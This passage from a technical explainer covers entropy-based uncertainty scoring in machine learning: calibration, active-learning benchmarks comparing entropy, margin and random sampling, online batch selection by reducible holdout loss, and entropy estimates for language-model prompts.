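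With two classes, temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged. It divides every message's log-odds by the same number, so the order of the messages by distance from zero stays the same. The filter would send the employee the same 20 messages from a pool before and after scaling. Even at a temperature of 2, the message with ten exclamation marks has an entropy of only 0.05 bits and remains at the bottom of the list.

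On a stream, temperature scaling can still change which points the learner queries. A prediction of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is below a threshold of 0.9 bits, so the learner skips the point. At T = 3, the prediction becomes 0.675 and the entropy rises to 0.91 bits, so the learner queries the point.

With more classes, even the ranking can change. Return to the 100 departments and compare two messages:

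| Message | Entropy at T = 1 (bits) | Entropy at T = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for one department, 0.05 spread over the other 99 | 0.62 | 5.50 |
| 0.5 for each of two departments, one in a billion for each other one | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Raising the temperature lifts small probabilities far more than large ones, and the first message has 99 small ones. The probability of its most likely department falls from 0.95 to 0.30, and its entropy rises well above that of the second message. *JUCAL* states that standard calibration can't change the relative ranking of uncertainties, but for entropy this holds in general only with two classes. Calibrating a model with many classes therefore also makes the many unlikely classes count for more in the entropy score. The margin between the top two probabilities is less sensitive to this, and here it still ranks the tied message first.

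### Calibrating disagreement separately

*JUCAL* calibrates an ensemble with two numbers instead of one. The first, c₁, is a temperature for each model's raw outputs. The second, c₂, stretches or shrinks the differences between the models around their average. If f_m is the raw output of model m and f̄ is the average over the models, the adjusted output is

$$\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2\, f_m}{c_1}$$

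Suppose an ensemble has two models. On a familiar message, both give log-odds of 1.5 in favour of "complaint", and the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 bits. On an unfamiliar message, the models disagree, giving log-odds of 5 and 1, yet the averaged prediction has a lower entropy of 0.58 bits. Setting c₂ to 2 and leaving c₁ at 1 changes the unfamiliar message's log-odds to 7 and −1 and raises its entropy to 0.95 bits. The familiar message stays at 0.69 bits, so the unfamiliar one now ranks higher. With two classes, no single temperature applied to the averaged predictions could reverse the ranking in this way.

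If all the models are confidently wrong in the same way, c₂ has no effect because there is no difference between them to amplify. The company can make this less likely by training each model on a different random sample of its labelled messages.

On six text-classification tasks, each with a full and a reduced data set, the two-number method gave ensembles of 50 models a log loss up to about 15% lower than a single temperature did. With five models, it usually beat 50 models calibrated with one temperature. These tests used a lot of labelled validation data and didn't involve choosing points to label. A learner with a few dozen labels would have trouble setting even two numbers reliably.

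### Querying where the probabilities are wrong

Labels held out for calibration can't be used for training. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) tested a baseline that set aside 20% of the labels to choose a temperature. Its accuracy was well below that of their own method, which uses all the labels for training.

Bui and colleagues' method estimates the calibration error of each unlabelled point from labelled points with similar predictions. If the model gives a message a complaint probability of 0.9, but only 70% of labelled messages with predictions near 0.9 are complaints, the estimated error is 0.2. The learner queries the points with the largest estimated errors and uses least confidence to break ties. Bui and colleagues found that calibration error determined most of the early choices and that uncertainty had more influence later.

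The final accuracies, averaged over ten runs on four image collections, were:

| Images | Random | Least confidence | Calibration error first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.2% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| House numbers | 87.6% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Clothing | 77.9% | 79.6% | 81.9% |
| Animals and vehicles | 63.8% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

The new rule also gave lower expected calibration errors, though a rival method that selects varied and uncertain points matched its accuracy on the animals and vehicles. In a separate run, Bui and colleagues multiplied each image's raw outputs by a different random factor before applying least confidence, and that learner ended up less accurate than theirs. Using a different factor for each image changes how the images rank by confidence, so this test shows the harm of uneven miscalibration, which a single temperature can't correct.

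The estimate depends only on the prediction, so it can miss errors confined to one group of messages. For example, the filter wrongly gives the refund messages a complaint probability of 0.99. If almost all the labelled messages with predictions near 0.99 are genuine complaints, the estimated error is close to zero for the refund messages too. Only labelling a refund message would reveal the mistake, so the company still needs some random queries.

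### The first labels

After two or three labels, a model's probabilities depend mostly on which messages happened to be labelled and how training started, so entropy is a poor guide to which messages to label next. Chilamkur and Hochbaum saw the same problem with more labels on Madelon, an artificial data set designed to be difficult. After 400 labels, their random forest was still close to guessing, and their entropy-and-distance rule reached 56.7%, against 58.9% for random selection.

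Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that learners with few labels should do the opposite of uncertainty sampling and choose typical, easy examples. They illustrate this with a pool in two parts. The easy part holds 80% of the points, and its error after m₁ labels is $e^{-m_1}$. The hard part holds 20%, and its error after m₂ labels is $e^{-0.1 m_2}$. The overall error is

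$$0.8\,e^{-m_1} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1 m_2}$$

At the start, a label in the easy part lowers the error 40 times as fast as a label in the hard part. After ten labels, eight in the easy part and two in the hard part (the average split under random selection), the hard part has the advantage, by a factor of about 60. It becomes the better choice just before the fifth label. The numbers are artificial, but Hacohen and colleagues prove that the same reversal occurs for a broad class of error curves, provided the two parts are learned independently.

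TypiClust needs no label predictions. It first trains a network on the unlabelled images to place similar images close together. It then divides the images into as many clusters as there are labels to request and queries one image from the densest part of each cluster. Choosing from dense regions avoids outliers, and taking one image per cluster limits duplicates.

Training on ten images chosen this way, with a method that also learns from the unlabelled images, gave 93.2% accuracy on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Hacohen and colleagues report a 39.4% improvement over random selection. Such results depend on the clusters roughly matching the classes. If the company wants to find a kind of complaint that occurs once in a thousand messages, the most typical messages are unlikely to include one.

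The number of labels at which a learner should switch to entropy varies by problem. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) describes SelectAL, which chooses between methods for small budgets and methods for large ones by comparing one of each with random selection. Replacing both methods with others of the same kinds left its decisions unchanged, so they seem to depend on the size of the budget rather than a quirk of one method.

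Blending the two aims avoids a sudden switch. In *Uncertainty Herding*, Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) do this with uncertainty coverage, a measure of how well a set of labelled points represents the parts of the pool where the model is uncertain. When the model is about equally uncertain everywhere, as it may be at the start, such a measure favours points with many neighbours. When each label represents only its immediate surroundings, it favours the most uncertain points. They add points greedily, as BatchBALD does, and report that their method matched or beat the best existing ones in essentially all their tests, with few labels and with many.

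## How many labels entropy saves compared with random choice

Researchers measure the benefit of choosing by entropy with a data set whose known labels are hidden from two learners. One learner requests labels for points chosen by entropy, and the other for points chosen at random. Both retrain after each new label and are tested on the same data. A plot of accuracy against the number of labels is called a learning curve, and the gain from entropy is the gap between the two learners' curves.

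One can measure this gap by counting the labels each learner needs to reach the same accuracy. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) did this in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They started their networks with 20 labelled images, added ten at a time, and computed each score with dropout switched on.

| Choice of images | Labels to reach 10% error | Labels to reach 5% error |
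|---|---|---|
| Random | 255 | 835 |
| Entropy | 165 | 355 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Least confidence | 120 | 295 |

Choosing by entropy took 35% fewer labels than random choice to reach the easier target and 57% fewer to reach the harder one. At the company's rate of 20 labels a day, the 480 labels saved at the harder target would spare the employee 24 days of work. But the figures are averages of only three runs, and every learner also used 100 extra labelled images to tune its training. If those images are counted, the savings fall to 25% and 51%.

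Because the saving depends so much on the target, *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) asks researchers to state and justify the target they use. The alternative is to compare accuracies at the same number of labels and average over the whole run, which gives the area under the learning curve. This measure needs no target, but it can hide the fact that two learning curves cross. A learner that starts well and then stalls may have the same area as one that starts badly and finishes ahead.

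A small difference in error rate between entropy and random sampling can correspond to a large difference in the number of labels needed. Suppose random sampling's error rate halves each time the number of labels quadruples. Cutting the error from 30% to 29% then takes 7% more labels, while cutting it from 10% to 9% takes 23% more.

### Small gains on tables

Yang and Loog compared entropy with random sampling on 44 two-class problems in *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016). They did 20 runs per problem, each starting with one label per class. Entropy did reliably better on 33 problems and reliably worse on four, with no clear difference on the rest. Its average area under the learning curve was 0.810, against 0.796 for random sampling, a lead of 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. The largest gain was 4.3 points, on a dataset of credit applications,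 and the largest loss was 2.5 points, on the "blood" dataset.

They also tested 80 pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Entropy beat random sampling on 58 pairs and lost on 15, but its average lead was only half a point. The eight more elaborate methods in the comparison all did worse than random sampling on average on these pairs.

*Is margin all you need?* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) made the comparison with neural networks on 69 tabular data sets, many with more than two classes. With 250 labels, margin sampling clearly beat random sampling on 38 data sets and was clearly worse on none. Its average relative gain in accuracy was 1% to 3%. Entropy did slightly less well than margin but also beat random sampling on about half the data sets. Results were similar when starting with 30 labels instead of 100, although the researchers had expected so few labels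 to make the scores unreliable.

This study contradicts the digit experiment on one point. When Bahri and colleagues computed entropy from dropout predictions, as Gal and colleagues had done, entropy did about as well as random sampling, and BALD did considerably worse. The entropy formula was the same with and without dropout, so the likely cause is the quality of the dropout networks' probabilities on these tables.

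In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with 92 data sets, three kinds of classifier, six batch sizes and 28 implementations of selection methods. The test covered about 4.6 million combinations of settings. Only the margin methods beat random sampling in the overall ranking. Entropy ranked close behind them, but below random sampling.

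The sizes of the gains are compatible with the earlier results, although this looks like a reversal. On most data sets, Gonsior and colleagues found differences of less than 1% between methods. They then ranked the methods, so a lead of 0.1 points could move a method up a full place. They also scored missing results as zero. If a method averages 80% and one run in 100 fails, the zero lowers its average by 0.8 points, about as much as separates most of the methods. The failures mainly affected slow methods, so they may not have lowered entropy's score much, but a ranking this close can't show whether entropy's average gain is slightly positive or slightly negative.

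In a benchmark from November 2026, Frey reports a gain with newer models. After the final label, a tabular foundation model had an average kappa of 0.542 when trained on labels chosen by margin, against 0.518 with random choices. The chosen labels also helped other models. CatBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, scored 0.526 with them, 0.525 with labels selected using CatBoost itself and 0.500 with random labels. A company that changes its classifier later may therefore keep most of the benefit of labels it has already bought.

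### How an experiment can mislead

Chance alone can produce a gap of the size these studies report. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* cites Ren and colleagues, who found that the reported performance of random sampling varies by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings. The paper therefore treats repeated runs of the random baseline as a minimum requirement.

Repeating runs on one data set isn't enough to rank methods reliably either. Gonsior and colleagues drew small subsets of their 4.6 million combinations and compared the resulting rankings of methods with the ranking from the full grid. With fewer than about 2,000 combinations, the rankings often differed. From about 4,000, they were nearly always similar, provided the combinations covered a wide range of settings. Most papers on a new method test far fewer, so two careful studies can easily lead to different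 recommendations.

The software matters too, which is more surprising. The scikit-activeml versions of entropy, least confidence and margin behaved more like one another than like the same methods in other packages. Gonsior and colleagues did not trace the cause, but they suspect small details such as how a program breaks ties.

The choice of metric can change which method performs best. Bahri and colleagues report that Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues found margin sampling better than random sampling when measured by accuracy, but random sampling best when measured by how well the classifier ranked the points. Uy's telescope experiment had a similar result.

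A badly trained baseline causes the most serious distortion. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) collects results for random sampling on CIFAR-10, a balanced set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. With the same type of network and 5,000 randomly chosen labelled images, one paper reported about 60% accuracy and another 82%. A selection method that adds three percentage points to the 60% network may add nothing to the 82% network.

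Lüth and colleagues tuned their networks once, before the first query, adjusting only the learning rate, the image distortions used in training and a penalty on large weights. The networks reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labels, where an earlier study had needed 1,000. The tuning also required a labeled validation set five times the size of the starting set. If very few labels were bought, that set would make up a large share of all the labels needed.

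### What unlabelled data can do without any selection

Many experiments use the pool of unlabelled points only as a source of queries, but a network can also train on these points in at least two ways. In self-supervised learning, it trains first on the unlabelled images, for example by learning to match two distorted copies of the same picture, and then on labelled ones. In semi-supervised learning, it trains on labelled and unlabelled images together.

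Lüth and colleagues tested semi-supervised and ordinary training, each with random and active selection. On CIFAR-10, semi-supervised learning with at most 500 randomly chosen labels averaged 93.3% accuracy over the run. Ordinary training with entropy selection averaged 85.0%, although it started with 1,000 labels and ended with 10,000. A study that compares entropy with random sampling only under ordinary training would not measure the much larger saving from semi-supervised learning.

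But semi-supervised training took about 80 times as long, and it did not noticeably help on two more realistic collections, one of skin lesions and one of traffic-camera images. Self-supervised training helped on all five collections and was much faster. The company has nearly 2,000 unlabelled messages left over every day, and training on those first may well help more than any change in how it picks the 20 to label.

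### Losses with few labels, gains with many

Lüth and colleagues' other datasets were CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes. They gave every learner three budgets. The low budget ended at 400 to 550 labels, the medium one at 2,000 to 2,750 and the high one at 8,000 to 11,000. On CIFAR-100, the budgets instead ended at 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 labels.

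The table shows entropy's average lead over random sampling in percentage points, computed from the published areas. The brackets show how many collections entropy did better on.

| Training | Low budget | Medium budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.6 (1 of 5) | −1.6 (2 of 5) | +1.3 (4 of 5) |
| Self-supervised | −1.5 (0 of 5) | +1.1 (3 of 5) | +1.3 (4 of 5) |
| Semi-supervised | −1.8 (0 of 3) | +0.3 (2 of 3) | not tested |

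Entropy won 16 of the 36 comparisons. It won eight of the ten with a high budget but only one of the 13 with a low budget. Each result is an average of three runs, and some of the gaps are smaller than the spread between runs, so the pattern across budgets is clearer than any single result.

A further test suggests that near-duplicates within a batch do not explain the early losses. On CIFAR-100 with self-supervised training, the researchers cut the number of queries per round from 500 to 50. The smaller rounds helped BALD, but at 1,500 labels they raised entropy's accuracy only from 46.8% to 47.1%, while random sampling stayed at about 49.8%.

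A more likely cause is that the model's early probabilities are poor. When self-supervised training gave the network a better start, entropy was already ahead of random sampling on average at the medium budget. But a good start isn't sufficient, since on CIFAR-10 entropy still trailed random sampling by 1.2 points at the low budget, where self-supervised networks averaged about 80% accuracy.

On tables and digits, by contrast, entropy or margin helped with as few as 100 to 200 labels. Models learn those tasks faster, and whether these methods help depends less on the number of labels than on how much the model has already learned. A small network can recognise most handwritten digits after 100 labels, while a network trained from scratch on photographs is still wrong more often than right after several hundred.

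The gain also fades eventually. Once both learners have labelled most of the useful points, their accuracy levels off at a similar height, and if they label the whole pool, they have the same data. Gonsior and colleagues found that most of the benefit of active learning comes while accuracy is still rising and that the later plateaus are often very similar. A study that tests only one labelling budget can therefore find that entropy helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on the size of the budget. *nnActive* (2025), a benchmark for outlining structures in three-dimensional medical scans, notes that most earlier work in its field tested only one budget.

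Results on text are just as mixed. Schröder and colleagues found that entropy beat random sampling on several text collections, while Ghose and Nguyen found no method that did so consistently. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), entropy was generally among the less efficient methods for sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics, but it was often among the best at medium budgets on one tabular data set.

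### Where classes are rare

The two versions of CIFAR-10 contain the same kind of photographs and differ only in class sizes. The imbalanced version contains 4,500 aeroplanes and 90 trucks, and the test set contains equal numbers of every class. With ordinary training and a medium budget, entropy scored 4.5 points lower than random sampling on the balanced version and 3.5 points higher on the imbalanced one.

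A random sample of 250 images from the unequal pool contains about two trucks. A network trained on only two trucks will be unsure about most of the others, so entropy tends to select them. Lüth and colleagues conclude that active learning in general gives its largest gains when classes are unequal in size, especially if the rare classes matter as much as the common ones. They suspect that researchers doubt active learning partly because they usually test it on balanced datasets.

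*Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025) found the same effect in a two-class medical task. With the same number of labels, the error rate was 6% for entropy sampling and 11% for random sampling, though the random runs varied by about five percentage points. Entropy sampling selected 35% of its images from the smaller class, more than that class's share of the data.

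Țifrea and colleagues balanced the classes first, which may also help to explain why they found random sampling better on data with many features. Yang and Loog's results suggest that the type of data may matter too. Entropy had the larger average area in all ten of their entries with 100 features or more, and seven of those consisted of images or text, which Țifrea and colleagues mostly left out. Neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, so an image with 784 pixels may behave like a point with far fewer features.

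### Entropy against margin

Yang and Loog's results apply equally to margin, because all their problems had two classes. With three or more classes, the evidence slightly favours margin, which narrowly outperformed entropy in tests by Bahri and colleagues and by Gonsior and colleagues. Margin also has no settings to tune.

Margin's advantage may also grow with the number of classes, as the argument about long tails of unlikely classes predicts, but this is less clear. Joshi and colleagues' results on letters fit the prediction. So do Gal and colleagues' results on digits, where least confidence, which also ignores the shape of the tail, needed 60 fewer labels than entropy to reach 5% error. Lüth and colleagues saw entropy's worst early loss, 5.6 points, on CIFAR-100, but they did not test margin. With a high budget, entropy led random sampling there by about one point. If the tail causes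 the early losses, the damage seems to shrink as the model learns to rule classes out. Margin is the safer default when there are many classes, particularly at the start.

### When a saving in labels is not a saving in work

All these comparisons count labels, but some points take longer to label than others. In *BioDCASE* (2026), a contest on identifying animals from sound recordings, learners could label up to 500 clips. Margin sampling's average precision over the run was 0.399, against 0.390 for random sampling, but its clips took 31% more effort to annotate by the contest's measure. With the same effort, random sampling could have labelled many more clips and would probably have scored higher than margin sampling. A method that chose clips for variety, without using uncertainty, did much better than both, at 0.460.

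Bensaoud and Kalita (2025), in *A Novel Active Learning Approach to Label One Million Unknown Malware Variants*, state that active learning can cut the human effort of annotation by 98.9% to 99.9%. For a million files, that leaves 1,000 to 11,000 for an expert to label, while the classifier labels the rest. The figure measures the saving over labelling every file by hand. A classifier trained on 1,000 random files would also spare the expert 99.9% of the work, so the percentage doesn't measure what choosing by entropy adds. Measuring that would require training one classifier on files chosen by entropy and another on the same number of random files, then comparing how many of the remaining files each one gets wrong.

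## Choosing examples during training when the labels are already known

Suppose the company finds two million old messages that staff labeled at the time. Labels now cost nothing, but training a large network on all the messages many times takes weeks of computing, much of it spent on messages the network already classifies correctly.

Online batch selection tries to skip those messages while training is under way. At each step, the program does the following:

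1. It draws a large batch at random, for example 320 messages.
2. It runs the current network on all 320 and computes a score for each.
3. It keeps the 32 messages with the highest scores.
4. It adjusts the network's parameters using only those 32.

It then draws the next 320 messages and repeats. Because one step barely changes the network, labels for similar messages overlap less here than when a learner requests a batch of labels at once.

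Scoring also takes computation. Computing a prediction takes at most a third of the work of training on the same message, so scoring 320 messages can take up to 3.3 times as much work as training on 32. The whole step can then take up to 4.3 times as much work as an ordinary one. At that upper limit, selection saves computation only if it cuts the number of steps by a factor of more than 4.3. It can still save time, because extra machines can share the scoring. *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks* (2015) reduces the scoring work by ranking examples by their latest known loss and recomputing only some of the losses.

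### Expected loss and actual loss

When the program already has the label, it can use the label to score the example. Suppose the network gives a message a 0.9 probability of being a complaint. The entropy is 0.47 bits, the same as for the coin that lands heads nine times in ten. This is the network's expected log loss if its predicted probabilities are correct.

If the model gives "other" a probability of 0.1 and that is the recorded label, the loss is 3.32 bits, about seven times the prediction's entropy of 0.47 bits. A message with a prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit and a loss of 1 bit whatever its label. Ranking by entropy therefore puts this message above the confident mistake, even though its loss is lower. The archive already contains the label that reveals the mistake, but entropy is calculated without it.

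Ranking by loss fails in a different way, by selecting mislabelled examples. Suppose 10% of the archive's labels are wrong and the network has learnt almost everything else. A batch of 320 then contains about 32 mislabelled examples. These have the highest losses, so they fill all 32 places.

Selecting the examples with the highest loss can favor mislabeled ones. In a 2021 workshop paper, Mindermann and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in three image datasets and found that the images with the highest loss were overwhelmingly those with changed labels. In the full version, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022), selecting by loss ended at 4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the same share of wrong labels, compared with 50% for random selection.

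Entropy doesn't seek out wrong labels in this way, though it still favours messages that have no clear answer.

### Subtracting the loss that will remain

Mindermann and colleagues wanted to pick the example that would most reduce the loss on a holdout set (labelled data kept out of training). Training on each candidate and measuring the result would take far too long. As with BALD, the calculation becomes practical when done in reverse. By Bayes' rule, a candidate's label lowers the log loss on the holdout labels by exactly as much as the holdout labels lower the log loss on the candidate's label.

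The exact calculation would need a second model that learns from both the holdout set and everything the network has trained on so far. Mindermann and colleagues train the second model once, on the holdout set alone. The result is the reducible holdout loss:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = L[y \mid x; D_t] - L[y \mid x; D_{ho}]$$

The first term is the current network's loss on the example, where D_t is the data it has trained on so far. The second is the loss of the model trained on the holdout set, D_ho, and estimates how much loss would remain even after good training.

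Here are four messages from the archive, with all scores in bits:

| Message | Network's probability for the recorded label | Holdout model's probability for it | Entropy | Loss | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Possibly sarcastic thank-you note | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 0 |
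| Request mistaken for a complaint | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 3.00 |

The thank-you note has the highest entropy, and the message with the wrong label has the highest loss. The request has the highest reducible holdout loss, which is the network's loss minus the holdout model's, because the holdout model has learnt the right answer from other messages. For the mislabelled message, the two losses cancel because the holdout model can't predict a wrong label any better than the network can.

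The score can also penalize rare examples as if they were noisy. If 1% of the holdout messages are in Portuguese, the holdout model will probably do badly on them. Its high loss then lowers the score of every Portuguese message in the archive, including those with correct labels. Mindermann and colleagues warn that their method could give rare groups lower priority for this reason, or higher priority because the network learns common groups sooner.

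### What the main experiment found

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets, keeping 10% of each large batch, a rate they hadn't tuned. The largest data set, Clothing-1M, has over a million clothing images from the web, sorted into 14 classes, and many of its labels are wrong. Averaged over five network designs, random selection needed 18 times as many training steps as selection by reducible holdout loss to reach the same accuracy. With the main design, selection by reducible holdout loss reached a final accuracy of 72%, compared with 70% for random selection and 65% for selection by loss.

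The holdout model can be much weaker than the network it helps to train. For Clothing-1M, a single model with an accuracy of about 62% was used for all 40 training runs. Even counting the computation for that model, the method matched the best accuracy of random selection with 2.7 times less computation. The gains were smaller on cleaner data. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 80% accuracy in 39 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 79 for random selection.

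The researchers also tried three scores that don't use labels: entropy, BALD and conditional entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. All three sped up training on MNIST's handwritten digits, but none did on CIFAR-10.

Conditional entropy succeeded on MNIST even though it favours the images whose labels look most random, probably because few digits are truly ambiguous, so almost any score that skips the easy ones helps. The CIFAR-10 result may be partly due to how the researchers sampled models. They used dropout that switched off only 5% of the network's units, so the sampled models may have been too alike for BALD to measure their disagreement well. That wouldn't explain why plain entropy also failed, since it doesn't depend on disagreement.

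### Choosing once with a smaller model

Choosing the training examples once, before the main training starts, takes less computation. In *Selection via Proxy*, Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019) trained a small network, which they call a proxy, on all the labelled data. They then computed the entropy of its predictions on every example and trained a larger network on only the highest-entropy examples.

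In tests by Mindermann and colleagues, this method always did worse than random selection from the whole data set during training, even when the labels were clean. On Clothing-1M, the network trained on the examples selected using the proxy reached 55% accuracy, against 70% for random selection.

Coleman and colleagues' own results are more mixed. The table shows error rates after training on 40% of the data:

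| Data | Random 40% | Highest entropy, by the large network | Highest entropy, by a small proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 4.9% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Amazon reviews, one to five stars | 38.4% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 32.2% | 34.9% | 32.2% |

Choosing high-entropy examples helped when the task was to tell good reviews from bad ones, but hurt when it was to predict the exact number of stars. Even a network trained on all the reviews got the number of stars wrong 36.6% of the time. Many of the reviews therefore probably don't show whether the writer gave three stars or four, and choosing by high entropy selects those reviews.

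More surprisingly, the small proxy chose better training data than the large network did in two of the three tests. As with the thank-you notes, a stronger network's high-entropy examples probably include a larger share of ambiguous ones.

Another drawback of choosing only once is that the entropies come from a fully trained proxy, which is no longer uncertain about the easy examples that a new, untrained network needs. In their workshop paper, Mindermann and colleagues instead used a small network to select its own examples during training and recorded their order, then trained a larger network on the same examples in that order. At each step, the larger network had therefore learnt from the same data as the small one.

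With a fixed selection, the network also never trains on the rest of the data. *Beyond Sample Hardness* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that keep 30% of an image collection. On Tiny-ImageNet, a random 30% chosen once gave 29.8% accuracy, while a new random 30% in every epoch gave 41.5%, more than any fixed selection method in the comparison at that rate. Some of the proxy method's poor performance on Clothing-1M may therefore come from keeping the same images throughout, regardless of the score used to choose them.

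### Weak labels from a voice assistant

Entropy did better in *Comprehensive Bench-marking of Entropy and Margin Based Scoring Metrics for Data Selection* (Sabbineni, Anand and Minakova, 2023). They wanted to add examples from a large pool of recorded requests to the training data for Amazon's Portuguese voice assistant. No person had labelled the requests. If a user rephrased a failed request and then let the assistant's response run without interrupting, the system used its interpretation of the new wording as the label.

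Such labels are often wrong, so the researchers first filtered the pool. The assistant computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each interpretation, and they kept only requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.85. This removed most of the requests the model could already handle and those most likely to be noisy. They then ranked the rest by the entropy of the classifier that assigns each request to a domain, such as music or weather. Adding requests equal in number to 5% of the existing training data gave the best results.

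Choosing examples by entropy cut domain errors by 6.1% compared with adding the same number at random. A cap on repeats and a minimum share for each domain raised the reduction to 7.2%. Before the cap, about 4,000 of the examples selected for one domain were copies of two requests.

The benchmark's other score, EL2N, uses the label. It is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and those of a perfect prediction, averaged over five training runs. The researchers call it margin-based, although it doesn't measure the gap between the two highest probabilities. With two classes, a prediction made with probability 0.9 scores 0.14 if it is right and 1.27 if it is wrong. They counted scores up to 0.15 as easy and scores of 0.6 or more as hard. A mixture with 90% easy examples cut domain errors by 4.1%, while one with 90% hard examples raised them by 3.1%. They suspect that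 the second mixture added too much noise, which would also be consistent with the failure of selecting examples by loss.

Several differences could explain why entropy helped here and failed on Clothing-1M. The filter removed many doubtful labels before entropy could select them. The new examples joined a large existing training set, so the model kept all its easy examples, whereas the Clothing-1M network trained only on images the proxy chose. The test also favoured entropy because it used the rarer 40% of user traffic, which a random sample covers poorly when the pool consists mainly of popular requests.

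The benchmark doesn't separate these effects. Entropy's gain was also narrow. Across all types of mistakes in interpreting a request, entropy with the cap and minimum share cut errors by only 0.55%, compared with 2.1% for the mostly easy EL2N mixture.

### Selection for language models

Reducible holdout loss has been less successful with language models. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, for fixed amounts of computing time. After 24 hours, the validation loss was 2.16 with reducible holdout loss and 2.10 with ordinary training. They then repeated a 12-hour comparison without counting the time spent on selection. Reducible holdout loss gave a slightly better validation loss than ordinary training, but slightly worse results on a set of language tasks. The time spent on scoring therefore doesn't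 fully explain why the method failed to improve on ordinary training.

Plain entropy has become rare in recent comparisons of batch selection. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) still lists a method that uses prediction entropy to choose tasks for training. But *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't test plain entropy, and Gan and colleagues leave it out of their main image comparison. These two studies therefore can't show that entropy would do worse than the newer scores.

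Chen and colleagues favour examples whose gradients agree with those of the other examples in the batch. A mislabelled example usually has a gradient that agrees with few others, so the method tends to drop it. With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, training on the selected half of each batch averaged 56.5% on four tasks, compared with 54.2% for the whole batch and 52.8% for the half with the highest loss. The method improves the model but doesn't save computation, because it computes gradients for every example before choosing.

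Gan and colleagues track each example's loss over time and whether it is rising or falling, because two examples with the same loss may be at different stages of learning. On Tiny-ImageNet, their method reached 45.9% accuracy using 30% of the images in each epoch, slightly more than the 45.0% from training on all of them.

Entropy is more prominent in 2026 work on tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model predicts one at a time. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the loss on each token by the entropy of the model's prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a wrong token and 0.1 to the correct one, the weight is only 0.11, which weakens the correction of a confident mistake. Querying in proportion to entropy has the same effect on average.

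Here, the researchers use entropy weighting deliberately to make the model learn less from tokens that contradict its confident predictions. When training on new material forces a model to abandon a confident prediction, the large correction can damage abilities it already has. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, averaged 81.1% on general tests before training on mathematics. This fell to 76.5% after ordinary training but only to 80.1% with entropy weighting, and the mathematics results were almost the same. However, the model also learns more slowly from tokens that would correct its confident errors.

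Tokens such as "umm" can be hard to predict, and so have high entropy, without being worth learning. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) therefore combines entropy with the probability of the correct token. It gives less weight to uncertain words that others could easily replace, and more to mistakes on tokens the model should have predicted confidently. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) uses entropy and the divergence between two predictive distributions to decide which tokens to leave out of training.

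## Choosing prompts and comparisons for language models

Suppose the company uses a language model to draft replies to its customers and wants to train it further. The learner now has to choose prompts, the texts to which the model responds. Choosing them by entropy requires a measure of how uncertain the model is about a whole reply. This uncertainty can't be computed by listing every possible reply, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^188 replies of 40 tokens.

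### Estimating entropy from a few replies

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one and continues from there. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Because entropy is average surprise, a program can estimate it by drawing N replies from the model and averaging their surprises:

$$H(y \mid x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n \mid x)$$

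Here x is the prompt and y_n is the n-th reply. If four replies have log-probabilities of −20, −24, −22 and −30, the estimate is (20 + 24 + 22 + 30)/4 = 24 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, and 24 nats are 34.6 bits.

The entropy estimate from these four replies has a standard error of about 2 nats, so the learner couldn't reliably rank this prompt above one that scored 22. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar add in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that very improbable replies strongly affect the average, and a small sample may contain none of them.

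### Long replies and different wordings

The estimate has two larger faults. The first is that longer replies score higher. If each token carries 0.5 nats of surprise on average, a 40-token reply scores 20 nats and a 200-token reply scores 100. A learner that uses this score will favour prompts that call for long replies, much as Hwa's parser favoured long sentences.

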